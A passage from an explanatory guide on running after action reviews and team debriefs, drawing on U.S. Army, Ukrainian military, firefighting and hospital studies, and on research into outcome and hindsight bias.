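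Facilitators also have to leave out topics that don't relate to what happened. Salter and Klein (2007), in *After Action Reviews: Current Observations and Recommendations*, studied 40 platoon and company AARs at the Army's Joint Readiness Training Center in Louisiana. Some facilitators had picked their topics in advance and kept to them whatever had happened. One asked whether the unit had taken any detainees and, although it hadn't, went on to discuss how to handle them as he had planned. The best facilitators tied every topic to a specific event in the exercise. A topic that can't be tied to one probably doesn't belong on the agenda.

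Where the review is held matters a little too. Soldiers should be able to see the ground they fought over, or at least a model of it, without facing into the sun. For indoor meetings, the Ukrainian project prefers a semicircle or a U shape to rows of chairs, because rows make it look as if the commander is there to teach and the soldiers to report.

### Run the meeting: a 40-minute agenda

The facilitator opens with the rules. Anyone with an observation that could help should offer it, nobody has the whole picture whatever their rank, and the AAR does not grade the event as a success or a failure. The facilitator or the commander then restates the mission and the standards. Subordinate leaders can restate the mission instead, which quickly shows whether they all understood it the same way. In a formal AAR, the opposing commander also explains his plan, using the same map.

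The group then goes through what happened, what went well or badly, and what to do differently. If participants have to say who did something, the Army prefers that they use the person's job title rather than their name. At the end, the facilitator sums up and leaves so the unit can talk in private.

Garvin's list of AAR questions differs from the 2013 guide only in what the group does after establishing the facts. In the guide, the group decides what was right or wrong, while in Garvin's list it asks why things happened. A team should do both, because if it only judges what happened, it won't know how to prevent the faults it finds.

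Salter and Klein report that the training center's handbook for observer-controllers suggests spending 25 percent of the time on what happened, 25 percent on why, and 50 percent on how to fix it. Garvin gives the same split and includes the review of the plan in the first 25 percent. This rule of thumb reserves half the meeting for discussing fixes, the part a team is most likely to run out of time for.

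The rule also depends on people agreeing on the facts quickly. The Ukrainian guide is for units that often have no instruments or observers, and it gives the largest share of the time to establishing what happened. A team without a timeline will probably need to do the same, and should book a longer meeting.

The agenda below applies the training-center rule to a team that has prepared a timeline. Several of the sample questions come from the Ukrainian guide.

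| Minutes | Topic | Sample questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | Purpose and rules | (The facilitator explains them.) |
| 2–5 | The plan and the standard | What were we trying to do? What would doing it well have looked like? |
| 5–10 | What happened | What is missing from this timeline? What did you see that other people didn't? |
| 10–20 | Why it happened | How did you understand the situation when you made that decision? Why did this part go better than we expected? |
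| 20–32 | What to keep and what to change | What would you do differently next time? What should we make sure to repeat? |
| 32–38 | Choosing two or three changes | When will we next get to try this? Who will make the change? |
| 38–40 | Reading back the decisions | Did the note-taker get that right? |

Ten minutes is enough time to discuss the causes of two or three issues. If the facilitator brings eight, the group will only have time to name them.

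The Army wants every AAR to produce a list of things to sustain and a list of things to improve. Someone other than the facilitator should write both down. The questions about what went well are easy to skip, and Garvin points out that success is harder to explain than failure because there are few clues to what made the difference when everything meets the standard.

### From a late platoon to a new procedure

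Morrison and Meliza's fictional tank company, used earlier to explain why a review should start with the plan, also shows how to use the facts to find a fix.

The company begins with the facts. The first platoon was late reaching its position. The plan implied that it would cover the second platoon from there, and the enemy destroyed the second platoon in the open. Both platoon leaders could accept this account because it contains no accusation against either of them.

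Morrison and Meliza don't say why the platoon was late, and they leave the company to choose its own way of coordinating covering fire with movement. Suppose the discussion shows that the first platoon took a slow route and the second assumed the first was already in position. The company could pick a better route, but next time a breakdown or a late order might cause the same delay. The assumption is the more important cause, because as long as platoons make it, any delay can leave one of them exposed.

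The company might therefore adopt a rule that no platoon starts across open ground until the platoon covering it has reported by radio that it is in position and can see the far side. Future orders would also state the covering task explicitly. The second platoon was forced to cross, and that could happen again, so the rule needs a fallback for when no report comes, such as using smoke or calling for artillery.

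This fix is specific enough to test at the next exercise, where an observer can write down when the first platoon reports and when the second one moves. If the second platoon moves before the report, the company hasn't followed its procedure. If it waits and the enemy destroys it anyway, the procedure isn't good enough. "Communicate better" or "the first platoon must move faster" would be much easier to agree on, but nobody would know from them what to do differently.

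### Follow up

Under the 2013 guide, a unit that performed a task badly should retrain on it immediately. If that isn't possible, its leaders should make sure the soldiers know they did not meet the standard and will retrain later. If the problem is in the unit's standing operating procedures (its written routines for recurring tasks), leaders should revise them and check that the unit uses the new version. The 2025 circular keeps both steps and also covers sharing lessons with the rest of the Army.

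A group can make some fixes itself but needs outside help with others. Garvin describes a sergeant in Haiti whose convoy came back hours late because a truck had stuck in the sand. The lesson from the short AAR was that he should have packed a tow bar. The first units to enter Port-au-Prince were surprised to find that they had to deliver babies. They quickly wrote up an AAR so that all medics would get basic obstetrics training, which no squad could have arranged alone.

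It also helps to plan how the team will act on the conclusions. The U.S. Army's *The Training Management Directorate underneath the Combined Arms Command* (2026) describes how commanders take AAR results to their regular training meetings, where they decide whether the unit is proficient enough or needs to repeat the event. A civilian team can take its two or three changes to the meeting where it already decides how people spend their time. The Cove, an Australian Army website, advises setting a date to check whether the team has carried out its plan. It suggests four to six weeks after the final AAR for a big exercise, or the following week for a small one. Larger organizations need a more formal way to track corrective actions, but a team of six can manage with a calendar entry.

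### Many small reviews or one large one

Marilyn Darling and Charles Parry, consultants who studied the Army's practice, argue that companies copied the meeting and missed the point of it. Salter and Klein reproduce their comparison of a typical end-of-project review with the Army's approach, which runs roughly as follows:

| | Typical end-of-project review | AAR practice |
|---|---|---|
| When people learn | At the end | Throughout the project |
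| Reason for holding it | A failure or a stressful period | The work is central to the organization's goals |
| When the team plans it | After the event | Before the event |
| Who meets | Everyone, once | Smaller groups, each with its own task |
| What they discuss | The whole process | Issues that matter for the next step |
| What comes out | A report with recommendations | A plan that the participants carry out themselves |

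In *Learning in the Thick of It*, Darling, Parry and Moore (2005) looked at reviews in more than a dozen companies, nonprofits and government agencies and found several ways that end-of-project reviews fail. At a large manufacturer, a project that had already broken down twice failed again. The leader of the third review had read the earlier reports, and after several grueling hours she realized that the team was "discovering" the same mistakes. A public agency asked team leaders to fill in a questionnaire at the end of their projects, which had often run for years. Few did, and their answers were mostly glowing and useless.

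Project managers at a telecom company were more diligent but did no better. They held rigorous reviews and added new checks for future projects after each one, but they never applied the lessons to their current projects. Within months the checks were causing delays. A team that adds a step after every AAR should sometimes ask which step it can remove.

Darling and colleagues contrast these organizations with the Army's Opposing Force, or OPFOR, a brigade of 2,500 that plays the enemy at the National Training Center in California. Each month it fights a better-equipped visiting brigade of more than 4,000, and it almost always wins, even though a third of its leaders leave every year.

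OPFOR's learning cycle starts before the battle. The commander issues orders that state the task, its purpose, his intent and the result he wants. Each subordinate leader then gives a "brief back", explaining the mission in his own words so that the commander can catch misunderstandings. Later that day or the next morning, everyone rehearses on a scale model of the battlefield. As the second in command calls out each phase, unit leaders walk to where they expect to be and explain what they will be doing. The brigade therefore enters the battle with a detailed prediction, which it can compare in the AAR with what happened.

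The brigade holds dozens of AARs in a week, one in each unit after each important phase. When time is short, an AAR may be a ten-minute huddle around the hood of a Humvee. The second in command often leads so the commander can listen. At the end the commander picks the two or three lessons most likely to matter in the next battle, and the units then hold their own AARs to work out how to apply them.

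OPFOR's leaders expect most first lessons to be incomplete or wrong. In one battle, the brigade was guarding a cave full of munitions when enemy infantry attacked by the route the brigade least expected. The obvious lesson was to hit the infantry before they got out of their trucks. To do that, scouts would have to choose better observation positions, and staff would have to learn to direct artillery at a moving target in the dark. The brigade would then have to check whether locating the infantry sooner affected the mission. With frequent AARs, it could test these ideas one after another during the same campaign.

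OPFOR's winning record isn't strong evidence that AARs work. The brigade fights on its own ground every month against newcomers, who also hold AARs. Moore once commanded the brigade, and all three writers worked for the same consulting firm. Their description is more useful as a working example of how to connect reviews to planning.

A civilian team can do a simpler version with what Darling and colleagues call a before-action review. Before an important piece of work, the team answers four questions:

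- What results do we intend, and how will we measure them?
- What challenges can we expect?
- What have we or others learned from similar situations?
- What will make us succeed this time?

The written answers also save time at the AAR, because the group doesn't have to reconstruct the plan from memory. A Ukrainian drone instructor describes a similar routine in the wartime guide. Before takeoff, the trainee pilot talks through the whole flight, including what could go wrong and how to respond. After landing, the pilot goes through it again, the navigator adds what they saw, and the instructor mentions only what both missed. The instructor believes pilots now need fewer flying hours to become effective, though he gives no figures.

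Small reviews also let a team improve its approach in stages. Garvin describes units in Haiti that were searching towns for guns, with little success at first. In their first AAR, soldiers recalled that local people were frightened of the military police's German shepherds, so they put the dogs in front at the next town. In the second, they noticed that they had met no women, so one unit put a woman visibly in command. In the third, they realized that people resisted less at home than in the street, so they switched to searching house by house. Each time, people cooperated more or the soldiers found more guns. A single review at the end of the mission would have come too late to help in any of these towns. Every town was different, so the results don't prove that each change worked, and using dogs to intimidate people raises ethical questions that an AAR about effectiveness won't cover.

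The business examples have similar limits. The Systems Thinker's *Emergent Learning in Action* describes a wine retailer that had to open 16 warehouses and treated the job as opening one warehouse 16 times. The first took six weeks, and the second, after an AAR, took two. Some of that improvement surely came from practice, as it did for the students who escaped the burning high-rise without any AARs. Darling and Parry (2004), in *Learning about Emergent Learning, Part 3*, draw their best practices from the retailer, Harley-Davidson, Shell Oil and the National Training Center. All were early adopters, so the sample may leave out companies that tried AARs and gave up.

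Even so, starting small and repeating is sensible. The Systems Thinker recommends committing to at least four or five linked sessions before judging whether AARs are worthwhile, because people need several rounds before they speak frankly about their leader's behavior. One large meeting is better when a team needs a detailed history of a whole project or general recommendations for other people. A long project can include both a series of small reviews and a large meeting.

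### How the form shrinks in combat

For units in combat, the Ukrainian guide reduces the AAR to five stages: settle people down and explain the rules, review the plan, review events, agree on the lessons, and close with some encouragement. Most stages can take a couple of minutes, but the guide warns against skipping any. In training, where there is more time, it suggests beginners plan for 30 to 60 minutes.

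When there isn't time even for the five stages, a unit can hold a hot wash. The guide's version has five questions: what was the intent, what really happened, what worked and what didn't, how can we keep the strengths and fix the weaknesses, and what have we learned that others should know?

A former drone crew commander with the call sign Jazz says his crew held a quick AAR in the vehicle as it drove away from contact with the enemy, or as soon as it reached its temporary base. They had only tens of minutes, so they covered the most important points and listed topics for later. At the base they serviced the equipment, studied the video and wrote their report, and could then hold a full AAR with better evidence. The guide stresses the early conversation because people forget some observations within hours or days and can't recover them.

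A medic with the call sign Laska described how her evacuation crew reconstructed failed missions step by step, and the members' memories often disagreed. In one review, they realized they had spent too long looking for a resuscitation mask, so they agreed where to keep it. Laska later lost her post on the crew after she reported the results of an AAR to a superior. Combat medics were not allowed to perform CPR, and the chief medical officer advised her to carry on as before but leave CPR out of her reports. A team should therefore agree before an AAR what will be shared outside the group and with whom.

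Laska also found that AARs helped her crew cope with losing patients. That may be true of her crew, but the trials of trauma debriefing are a reason not to count on AARs for this.

Sometimes it is better to postpone the AAR. The Ukrainian project leaves this to the commander's judgment and notes that twenty minutes of rest may do a unit more good than a discussion. But the guide criticizes units that only ever use the five quick questions, or "hot wash", a term that comes from soldiers' habit of dunking their weapons in hot water after firing to rinse off sand and grime. It compares these units to soldiers who never take the weapon apart to clean it properly.

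## Leading the discussion without turning it into a lecture

The Army has told its facilitators since at least 1993 to ask questions and stay out of the discussion, but many lecture anyway. Salter and Klein studied 40 AARs, attending six and watching the rest on video. The training center gave new observer-controllers a three-day course that included an 80-minute class on AARs, whose slides warned against lecturing. Some of the AARs were close to perfect, but in others the observer-controller talked almost the whole time, while the soldiers read out a few slides and answered yes or no.

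Salter and Klein describe how AARs became lectures, though they don't count how many did. Facilitators arrived with slides and felt obliged to get through them all. One had written a pre-combat inspection checklist and kept trying to get the unit to adopt it, although the soldiers said they already had their own. Very few facilitators were arrogant. Most wanted to pass on what they knew, and some long-serving ones had the same trouble as the novices.

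Salter and Klein report that Downs, Johnson and Fallesen analyzed six videotaped AARs of command groups in 1987 and counted 1,959 comments and 354 questions, or about 5.5 comments per question. Most of the questions were about a specific piece of performance, not the reasons for it or what to do in future. Groups participated most where the leader asked the most questions, though six tapes aren't enough to establish whether the questions increased participation or the reverse.

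Justin Gubler later reviewed tapes of 17 platoon and company AARs and found high participation in only four, which Salter and Klein cite as "25%". In *Military Simulation Worlds and Organizational Learning*, Proctor and Gubler (1998) analyzed what seem to be the same 17 sessions. Participants and facilitators identified 401 problems. They named at least one task that might help with 220 of them, but worked out a full solution, including the task's conditions and standard, for only 40. That averages about 24 problems and two or three full solutions per session.

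Sessions produced more solutions when the soldiers themselves asked more questions (a correlation of about 0.82, where 1 is a perfect match) and when they had more discussion among themselves (about 0.66). Soldiers also asked more questions when the facilitator asked focused, open ones. These correlations come from 17 sessions, and a capable unit might both talk more and solve more regardless of what the facilitator did.

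The group can also push a facilitator into lecturing. Bliss, Minnis and colleagues (2010), in *A Theoretical and Practical Evaluation of the U.S. Army's After Action Review*, watched six AARs on video at the National Training Center. They thought the facilitators were generally organized, encouraging and willing to give up control. But the groups, of about 25 people each, mostly listened, deferred to rank, focused on personal blame and were reluctant to criticize, and the facilitators responded by instructing more. Participants sat in rows with the senior people near the front, and they knew that cameras were recording them.

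### Questions, silence and who speaks first

"Did you check the route?" is a poor question because people can answer it in one word and it reveals what the facilitator thinks went wrong. Salter and Klein heard better discussions when facilitators said "Talk me through it" or asked "How did that work?" Some facilitators put a photograph of the unit on the screen and asked what was going on in it.

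The group should agree on the facts before it discusses causes, because people who have already settled on an explanation tend to remember events that fit it. *Establishing an Intellectual and Theoretical Foundation for the After Action Review Process* (Bliss, Minnis and colleagues, 2011) recommends that team members check one another's accounts and look at recordings, to keep false memories from forming. Checking works best if the accounts are independent, but people who speak later can be influenced by what they have already heard. So it makes sense for everyone to spend three minutes writing down what they saw, and one thing they would change, before anyone talks. The notes also give quieter people something to read out.

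Junior people should usually speak first. In the AARs that Salter and Klein admired, the facilitator asked the lowest ranks first about strengths and weaknesses. The first few comments came slowly, but every driver and gunner had some ideas. The leaders then confirmed or corrected these points, or explained how they planned to fix the problems. When leaders go first, they make most of the obvious points and the juniors struggle to add anything. The same order works for restating the plan at the start.

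Keene (1994), in *Suggestions for After Action Review Facilitators*, warns that asking each person in turn for strengths and weaknesses isn't enough. It bores everyone except the speaker and doesn't get the group discussing how they work together. A quick round can still be a good start if the facilitator then picks one or two answers for the whole group to discuss.

After asking a question, the facilitator has to wait for an answer, but Salter and Klein saw few who could. Some answered their own questions when nobody spoke. Others turned to the platoon leader or first sergeant each time, and after a few minutes the rest of the unit more or less stopped participating. Salter and Klein advise rephrasing a difficult question once and then staying quiet until someone responds.

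It also helps if the leader names one of their own mistakes near the start. The mistake should be specific and have had consequences, such as sending an ambiguous instruction. A vague admission like "I should have supported you all more" doesn't show anyone that it is safe to admit an error. *After-Action Reviews: The Good Behavior, The Bad Behavior, And Why We Should Care* (Crowe, Allen and colleagues, 2017) provides some indirect support for this. It reports what 119 firefighters said makes a good AAR, and about 15 percent of their points were about accepting responsibility for mistakes. The leader can do this in two sentences and then keep quiet until the others have spoken, so that junior members still go first on everything else.

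Facilitators can still have opinions. Seelandt and colleagues describe several "debriefing myths" that put hospital staff off debriefing, including the belief that debriefers must be neutral and nonjudgmental. Keene says that if the group misses an important point, the facilitator has to raise it and provide specific evidence. The easiest way is to state the evidence and then ask about it: "According to the log, the first call came twenty minutes after the alert. What was happening during that time?" That is harder to dismiss than "you were slow", and it allows for an explanation the facilitator hasn't thought of. Facilitators with relevant stories of their own should first ask whether anyone else has had a similar experience, and save theirs for the end.

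### The same mistake discussed badly and well

Suppose a small nonprofit has emailed 400 donors an annual report with last year's budget chart in it, and the director is leading the debrief.

In a weak version, the director opens by saying that the wrong chart went out because nobody checked the final file. She asks the editor, "Weren't you supposed to check it?" The editor says yes. The director asks whether everyone agrees that this can't happen again, and everyone does. The team resolves to be more careful, and the meeting ends after two minutes.

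In a better version, the director puts a timeline on the screen and says she made a mistake by asking for a change to the chart twenty minutes before the deadline. She asks the assistant who assembled the report to explain how he found the chart. He says there were two files named "final" and he took the newer one. Nobody speaks for a while, and the director waits. Then the designer says she opened the old file that afternoon to copy the colors and must have saved it, which would have made it look newer. The editor adds that she did check the report at noon, but didn't know anyone had changed it since. The director asks what would have alerted her. The team decides to send the report back to the editor if anyone changes it after her check, and to put old charts in a separate folder.

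In the weak version, the director's theory was wrong, since the editor had checked the report. The director didn't find this out because she asked only questions that invited agreement. The better version might take ten minutes and produces two changes that the team can check when the next report goes out.

Salter and Klein saw a real discussion go the same way after a soldier fired a weapon by accident. The facilitator asked the unit what it had learned, and the discussion went beyond the obvious lesson that the soldier should have had the safety on. It revealed that he had very little training on that weapon. The platoon leader said he would use the incident to make sure everyone was proficient with every weapon in the platoon.

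### Who should lead

A team can bring in an outside facilitator, let its own leader run the debrief, or run it together from a written guide. The pooled results conflict on how much a facilitator adds, so two recent hospital studies of teams that led their own debriefs deserve a close look.

For *Facilitator-guided vs self-guided debriefing in immersive virtual reality paediatric emergency training*, researchers in Copenhagen randomly assigned 12 pairs, each a trainee doctor and a nurse, either to debriefs led by an experienced debriefer or to debriefs they led themselves. After a lecture and a practical workshop, each pair treated four virtual children with emergencies such as sepsis and anaphylaxis, and had 20 minutes to debrief after each case. Both groups used the same debriefing script. A week before the training and a month after it, every pair treated a mannequin on camera, and two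 raters scored the videos without knowing which group the pair was in.

| Measure | With a facilitator | Self-guided |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in teamwork (scale of 0 to 10) | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Gain in following the standard assessment sequence (scale of 0 to 3) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Change in time to critical actions | 100 seconds faster | 145 seconds faster |
| Participants' rating of the debriefing (scale of 1 to 7) | 6.3 | 4.9 |

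The self-guided pairs improved about as much but thought considerably less of their debriefs, perhaps because they doubted their ability to run one. A team that gives up on self-led debriefs because they feel amateurish may be dropping something that works just as well.

The trial was too small to show that the two methods are equivalent. Only ten pairs completed it, four of them with a facilitator. The difference in teamwork scores could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 points in favor of having a facilitator to 1.1 points against, and 0.7 points would be more than half of the facilitated group's gain. Both groups were debriefed, so the trial also can't show how much of the improvement came from the debriefs rather than the lecture, workshop and practice.

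Seelandt and colleagues tested the other kind of support, an app that takes a team through the debrief. The Zurich Debriefing App recommends who should moderate, offers topics such as leadership or speaking up, and suggests questions for each phase. In their pilot, 22 anesthesia staff in teams of two or three used it between two patients, while another team relieved them. The debriefs averaged 12.5 minutes. The average team performance score rose from 4.27 to 4.66, though practice could account for the increase. The study shows that a busy clinical team can fit in a structured debrief without a facilitator, at least if another team covers for them. All but one of the participants already knew debriefing from simulation training, so beginners might find it harder.

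For routine work, a team that gets on reasonably well can start with a written guide and take turns asking the questions. An outside facilitator is worth bringing in when the debrief is mainly about the leader's own decisions, when the team is in conflict, or when people have said little in previous debriefs. The leader is often the easiest facilitator to find, and may be the only person who can commit the team to a change, but has to work harder than anyone else to let others answer first.

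Giving a second person permission to interrupt the leader helps. In many of the best AARs that Salter and Klein saw, two observer-controllers worked as a pair and added to each other's comments. This made the discussion less formal and showed the soldiers that they could join in. Salter and Klein recommend that either partner, regardless of rank, be able to stop the other from monopolizing the session.

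### Psychological safety

Psychological safety is a team's shared belief that no one will be punished for admitting errors or disagreeing. It matters in a debrief because some of the most useful information exists only in people's heads. A file's history can show that the designer saved the old chart at 3:10, but only she can explain why. A team without psychological safety can still put together an accurate timeline, but it will have trouble finding the causes.

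Firefighters seem to agree. When Crowe and colleagues asked them what makes a bad AAR, 36 percent of the comments were about assigning blame, 35 percent were about an atmosphere in which people can't speak freely, and only about 2 percent were about holding the AAR too late. Respect and a safe environment were the most common answer for good AARs, at 30 percent of comments. These percentages don't show how many firefighters held each view, and only about a quarter of the department's staff responded. The results show what participants care about, which may differ from what makes an AAR effective.

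Ground rules can help. *After Action Review*, from the International Association of Chiefs of Police, rules out "searches for the guilty", keeps the discussion in house, and excludes AARs from personnel evaluations. It also promises that mistakes employees admit in an AAR won't be held against them later. A facilitator should check that management will keep that promise before reading it out. The Ukrainian medic lost her post after reporting the results of an AAR, and that probably affected her colleagues' candor more than any ground rule could.

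Debriefs depend on psychological safety and may also build it, though this second effect is less clear. It could plausibly happen when someone admits a small mistake, the group responds by fixing the process, and the next person finds it easier to admit a larger one. In a second survey by Crowe and colleagues, of 311 firefighters in another city, those who reported better behavior in their AARs also reported stronger safety norms in their crews. The link was stronger among those who thought their crews held AARs often.

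That result fits the idea that debriefs change a team's culture, but it would look the same if good crews hold better AARs. All the answers came from a single survey, so they can't show which came first. The "safety norms" were about physical safety, such as whether a supervisor discusses how to improve it. A crew can be strict about helmets and still punish anyone who disagrees with the captain.

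The Zurich study doesn't settle the question either. Seelandt and colleagues measured psychological safety with a questionnaire after the debriefs, and tested whether reflective comments were more closely linked to later performance in teams with more of it. They found no effect, but with 22 people they could easily have missed one, and they didn't test whether the debriefs themselves increased psychological safety. They also report that teams did better when senior physicians made more reflective comments. That would support having leaders reflect aloud, but the result is based on eight physicians and isn't statistically significant by the usual threshold (*p* = 0.061).

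A team that isn't sure how safe its members feel speaking up should therefore start by debriefing routine work in which little went wrong, as the Zurich teams did. It should leave its most painful failure until members have seen how the group treats small admissions. After each debrief, it can ask everyone to answer one question anonymously: "Was there anything relevant that you decided not to say?" If several people keep answering yes, the facilitator probably can't solve the problem just by asking better questions, and someone should find out what those people are afraid of.

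### Signs that a session is failing

It is hard for facilitators to notice that they are lecturing while they are talking. Salter and Klein suggest that senior staff drop in unannounced for five or ten minutes and give the facilitator feedback afterwards. They also made a scale that rates an AAR on 23 items, including whether the facilitator discusses the ground rules and whether everyone contributes. In a small team, an unannounced visit from the boss could do more harm than good, so it is better to ask a colleague to sit in and keep a tally. The signs below are mostly based on problems described by Salter and Klein, Bliss and colleagues, and Crowe and colleagues. The remedies are suggestions.

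| Warning sign | What to try |
|---|---|
| The facilitator makes several statements for every question | Ask only questions for the next five minutes |
| Most answers are "yes", "no" or a nod | Ask someone to talk the group through what they did |
| The facilitator answers their own questions | Rephrase once, then wait |
| Everyone looks at the boss before speaking, or the same two people always answer | Ask the people who did the hands-on work, and have the boss speak last |
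| A slide or topic has no connection to anything that happened | Skip it |
| The facilitator tells stories about other projects | Ask whether anyone in the room has had a similar experience |
| People argue about whose fault it was | Return to the timeline and ask what each person knew at that point |
| Everyone says it went fine | Have each person write down one thing they would change |
| The facilitator writes the group's conclusions in their own words | Give the pen to someone else |
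| Half the time has gone and there is a long list of problems but no fixes | Choose two problems and drop the rest |

None of these signs proves that people aren't learning, and there is no validated target for the ratio of questions to comments. A group can also have a lively discussion without identifying a cause or agreeing on a change, so the observer should note what the group decided as well as who spoke.

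A failing session can often recover. Salter and Klein saw several poor AARs improve suddenly near the end, when the facilitator finally asked the soldiers what they would keep and what they would fix. So an observer who sees trouble after ten minutes should pass the facilitator a note instead of saving the criticism for afterwards.

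## Judging decisions when results are late or depend on luck

A debrief can be frank, well led and based on a good timeline, and still teach a team something false. This usually happens because the team sees one result and finds a cause that seems to fit it.

Suppose a research team needs 60 volunteers for a study by the end of March. It recruits through a charity's newsletter and gets 41. In the debrief, everyone agrees that the newsletter was a mistake because it goes out only once a month. But the team knew that when it chose the newsletter, and if 70 people had signed up, it might have praised the same schedule for not pestering readers. The monthly schedule may have caused the shortfall, but a single result can't establish that. Better questions from the facilitator won't necessarily help, because nobody is holding anything back.

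Two biases make this kind of mistake more likely. Outcome bias is judging a decision by how it turned out rather than by what the decision-makers could have known. Hindsight bias is believing, after learning an outcome, that it was more predictable than it was.

### Outcome bias

In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate a series of medical decisions. In one case, a 55-year-old man had to stop working because of pain from a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 percent of patients die from it. His physician decided to go ahead. The students rated the thinking behind the decision on a scale from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). Their average rating was 0.85 when they read that the operation had succeeded and −0.05 when they read that the man had died,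 although the two versions were otherwise identical.

Across seven pairs of cases like this, a good outcome raised the rating by an average of 0.70 points. The real effect may be larger, because every student saw both versions of each case and many said they had remembered their earlier answer and repeated it. Baron and Hershey then asked eight of the students whether outcomes ought to count. Seven said no, though all seven had shown the bias. Four of the eight said they had ignored the outcomes, but they had also rated the successes higher.

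A student might still have suspected that the physician knew something the description left out. Baron and Hershey therefore ran another experiment with bets on a fair roulette wheel, where the bettor could know nothing beyond the stated odds. A man could take $200 or an 80 percent chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated the choice to gamble at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. The outcome of the gamble affected ratings even when he turned it down. People rated taking the $200 at 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

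Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. The effect was large, at *d* = 1.10 when the physician made the decision and 0.77 when the patient did. Unlike the original students, most of these participants thought the outcome should count, and rated its importance about 4.3 out of 5 on average. Only 44 leaned towards thinking it shouldn't count, and they were biased too (*d* = 0.64). A facilitator therefore can't assume that a team agrees that outcomes shouldn't count, or that agreeing will prevent the bias.

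Outcomes should sometimes count when judging a decision. Baron and Hershey point out that an outcome is fair evidence if the judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, because a bad result makes it more likely that someone ignored a warning. A result can also improve later estimates, just as drawing one card from an unfamiliar deck gives you a little information about how many of its cards are red.

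A team reviewing its own work can easily confuse the question of whether it decided well with the question of whether it should decide the same way next time. The answer to the first depends on what the team knew or could have found out when it decided, and once the team has established that, the result adds nothing. The result is still relevant to the second question.

### Hindsight bias

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003), Fischhoff gave students in Israel short descriptions of unfamiliar events, such as the British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Each description came with four possible outcomes. One group estimated how likely each outcome was without knowing what had happened. Four other groups made the same estimates after reading that one of the outcomes had happened, and each group was given a different outcome.

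Students who didn't know the outcome gave the British a 34 percent chance of winning, while those who thought the British had won gave them 57 percent. Students who had read, falsely, that the Gurkhas had won gave them a 38 percent chance, compared with 21 percent among those who didn't know the outcome. In all 24 of Fischhoff's comparisons of this kind, people rated an outcome as more likely when they had been told it happened, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

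The outcome also changed which facts seemed important to students. On a seven-point scale, students who thought the British had won gave a relevance rating of 5.8 to the statement that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who thought the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.1. Reviewers could easily come to see the newsletter's monthly schedule as a "cause" in the same way.

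Asking people to ignore what they know doesn't help much. When Fischhoff told another group to answer as they would have if they hadn't known the outcome, the average distortion was 9.2 points, not significantly lower than before. It was 8.7 points when students guessed how other students who didn't know the outcome had answered. So a group is unlikely to succeed when a facilitator asks it to set aside how things turned out.

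Replications of these experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a replication database entry, lists one success and two failures. Chen and colleagues (2021) found a clear effect among 890 people (*d* = 0.60). Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, found no reliable difference among 431 Brazilians, and only a small effect (*d* = 0.12) when they pooled all their comparisons. The other failed replication, Pinto (2024), has a similar title and reports its result in almost the same words, so the two may be the same study. Chen and colleagues also replicated a related experiment on how people judge scientific findings and found an effect of *d* = 0.40 among 608 people, according to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*. The size of the bias probably depends a good deal on the story and the participants, so not every debrief is likely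 to show a strong effect.

The most relevant evidence for teams is about how people remember their own forecasts. Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to predict what would happen on President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the same people tried to recall their predictions. They overestimated the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened, and underestimated those they had given to events they believed had not.

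This can prevent learning. If a shortfall of 19 volunteers seems in retrospect to have been likely, the team has little reason to ask what was wrong with how it forecasts, and may only blame itself for not acting on what it supposedly knew. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), a retrospective on the original paper, warns that seeing no surprises in the past can lead to many in the future.

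Hindsight bias may also be partly a side effect of real learning. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* follows up a 2023 study by Groß and colleagues, which found that the bias appeared together with better estimates of new items in the same domain. Teams need to learn from results, but they can write down their forecasts beforehand to guard against the bias.

### Reviewing successes as well as failures

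Teams usually look hardest for causes when something has gone wrong. *After-Event Reviews* (Ellis and Davidi, 2005) tested whether they should look as hard for causes after successes. The participants were 98 soldiers in two companies of an elite Israeli unit who were taking a navigation course. Each soldier memorized a route and walked it alone without a map, trying to reach about five points as quickly as possible. After every exercise, he spent about 15 minutes reviewing it with a commander.

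In one company the commanders asked only about problems, which was the unit's usual practice. In the other they also asked about the decisions behind the parts that went well. The new reviews began after the first of four exercises in the course's second week. These were the average scores in the other three, which became harder each time:

| Exercise | Failures only | Successes and failures |
|---|---|---|
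| First | 54 | 46 |
| Second | 66 | 64 |
| Third | 71 | 76 |

The soldiers who reviewed both gained 30 points and the others gained 17. Ellis and Davidi treat this difference as statistically significant, but their test result (*F* = 3.795, with 1 and 74 degrees of freedom) corresponds to a *p*-value of about 0.055, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The company that improved more also started lower, so it had more room to improve. It finished five points ahead, which catching up alone wouldn't explain, but that lead is small given that individual scores typically varied by around 20 points. The army allowed only whole companies to be assigned to each method, so a difference between the two sets of commanders could have produced the same result.

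Ellis and Davidi's explanation is that people ask why they failed but stop asking once they succeed. To test this, they interviewed ten soldiers from each company. At first, soldiers named about seven causes for a failed exercise and four for a successful one. After a week of reviewing both successes and failures, soldiers in the second company named about seven causes for their successes, while those in the first company still named four. Two months later, the first company also began reviewing both, and its number rose to seven. The soldiers also began to attribute their successes more to how they had planned and studied the route.

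These interviews show that the reviews made people think more about their successes, but not that the extra causes they named were correct. Someone who names seven causes may be no more accurate than someone who names four. Navigation also has a clear result, because a soldier either reaches the point or doesn't. Ellis and Davidi limit their findings to tasks with definite right and wrong answers, though they expect the findings to apply to matters of judgment if people get definite feedback.

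In a follow-up study, Ellis, Mendel and Nir (2006) found that people improved most after a success when they reviewed what they had done wrong. After a failure, a review helped whether it covered their correct actions or their mistakes. This suggests that a team reviewing a success should not only list its strengths but also look for errors that the good result would otherwise hide.

Another reason to review successes, which doesn't depend on these experiments, is that they provide a comparison. If the research team looks only at studies that missed their targets, it may find that all of them recruited through monthly newsletters. It can't judge whether the newsletters were part of the problem without checking how many successful studies recruited that way too.

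### How much one result should change

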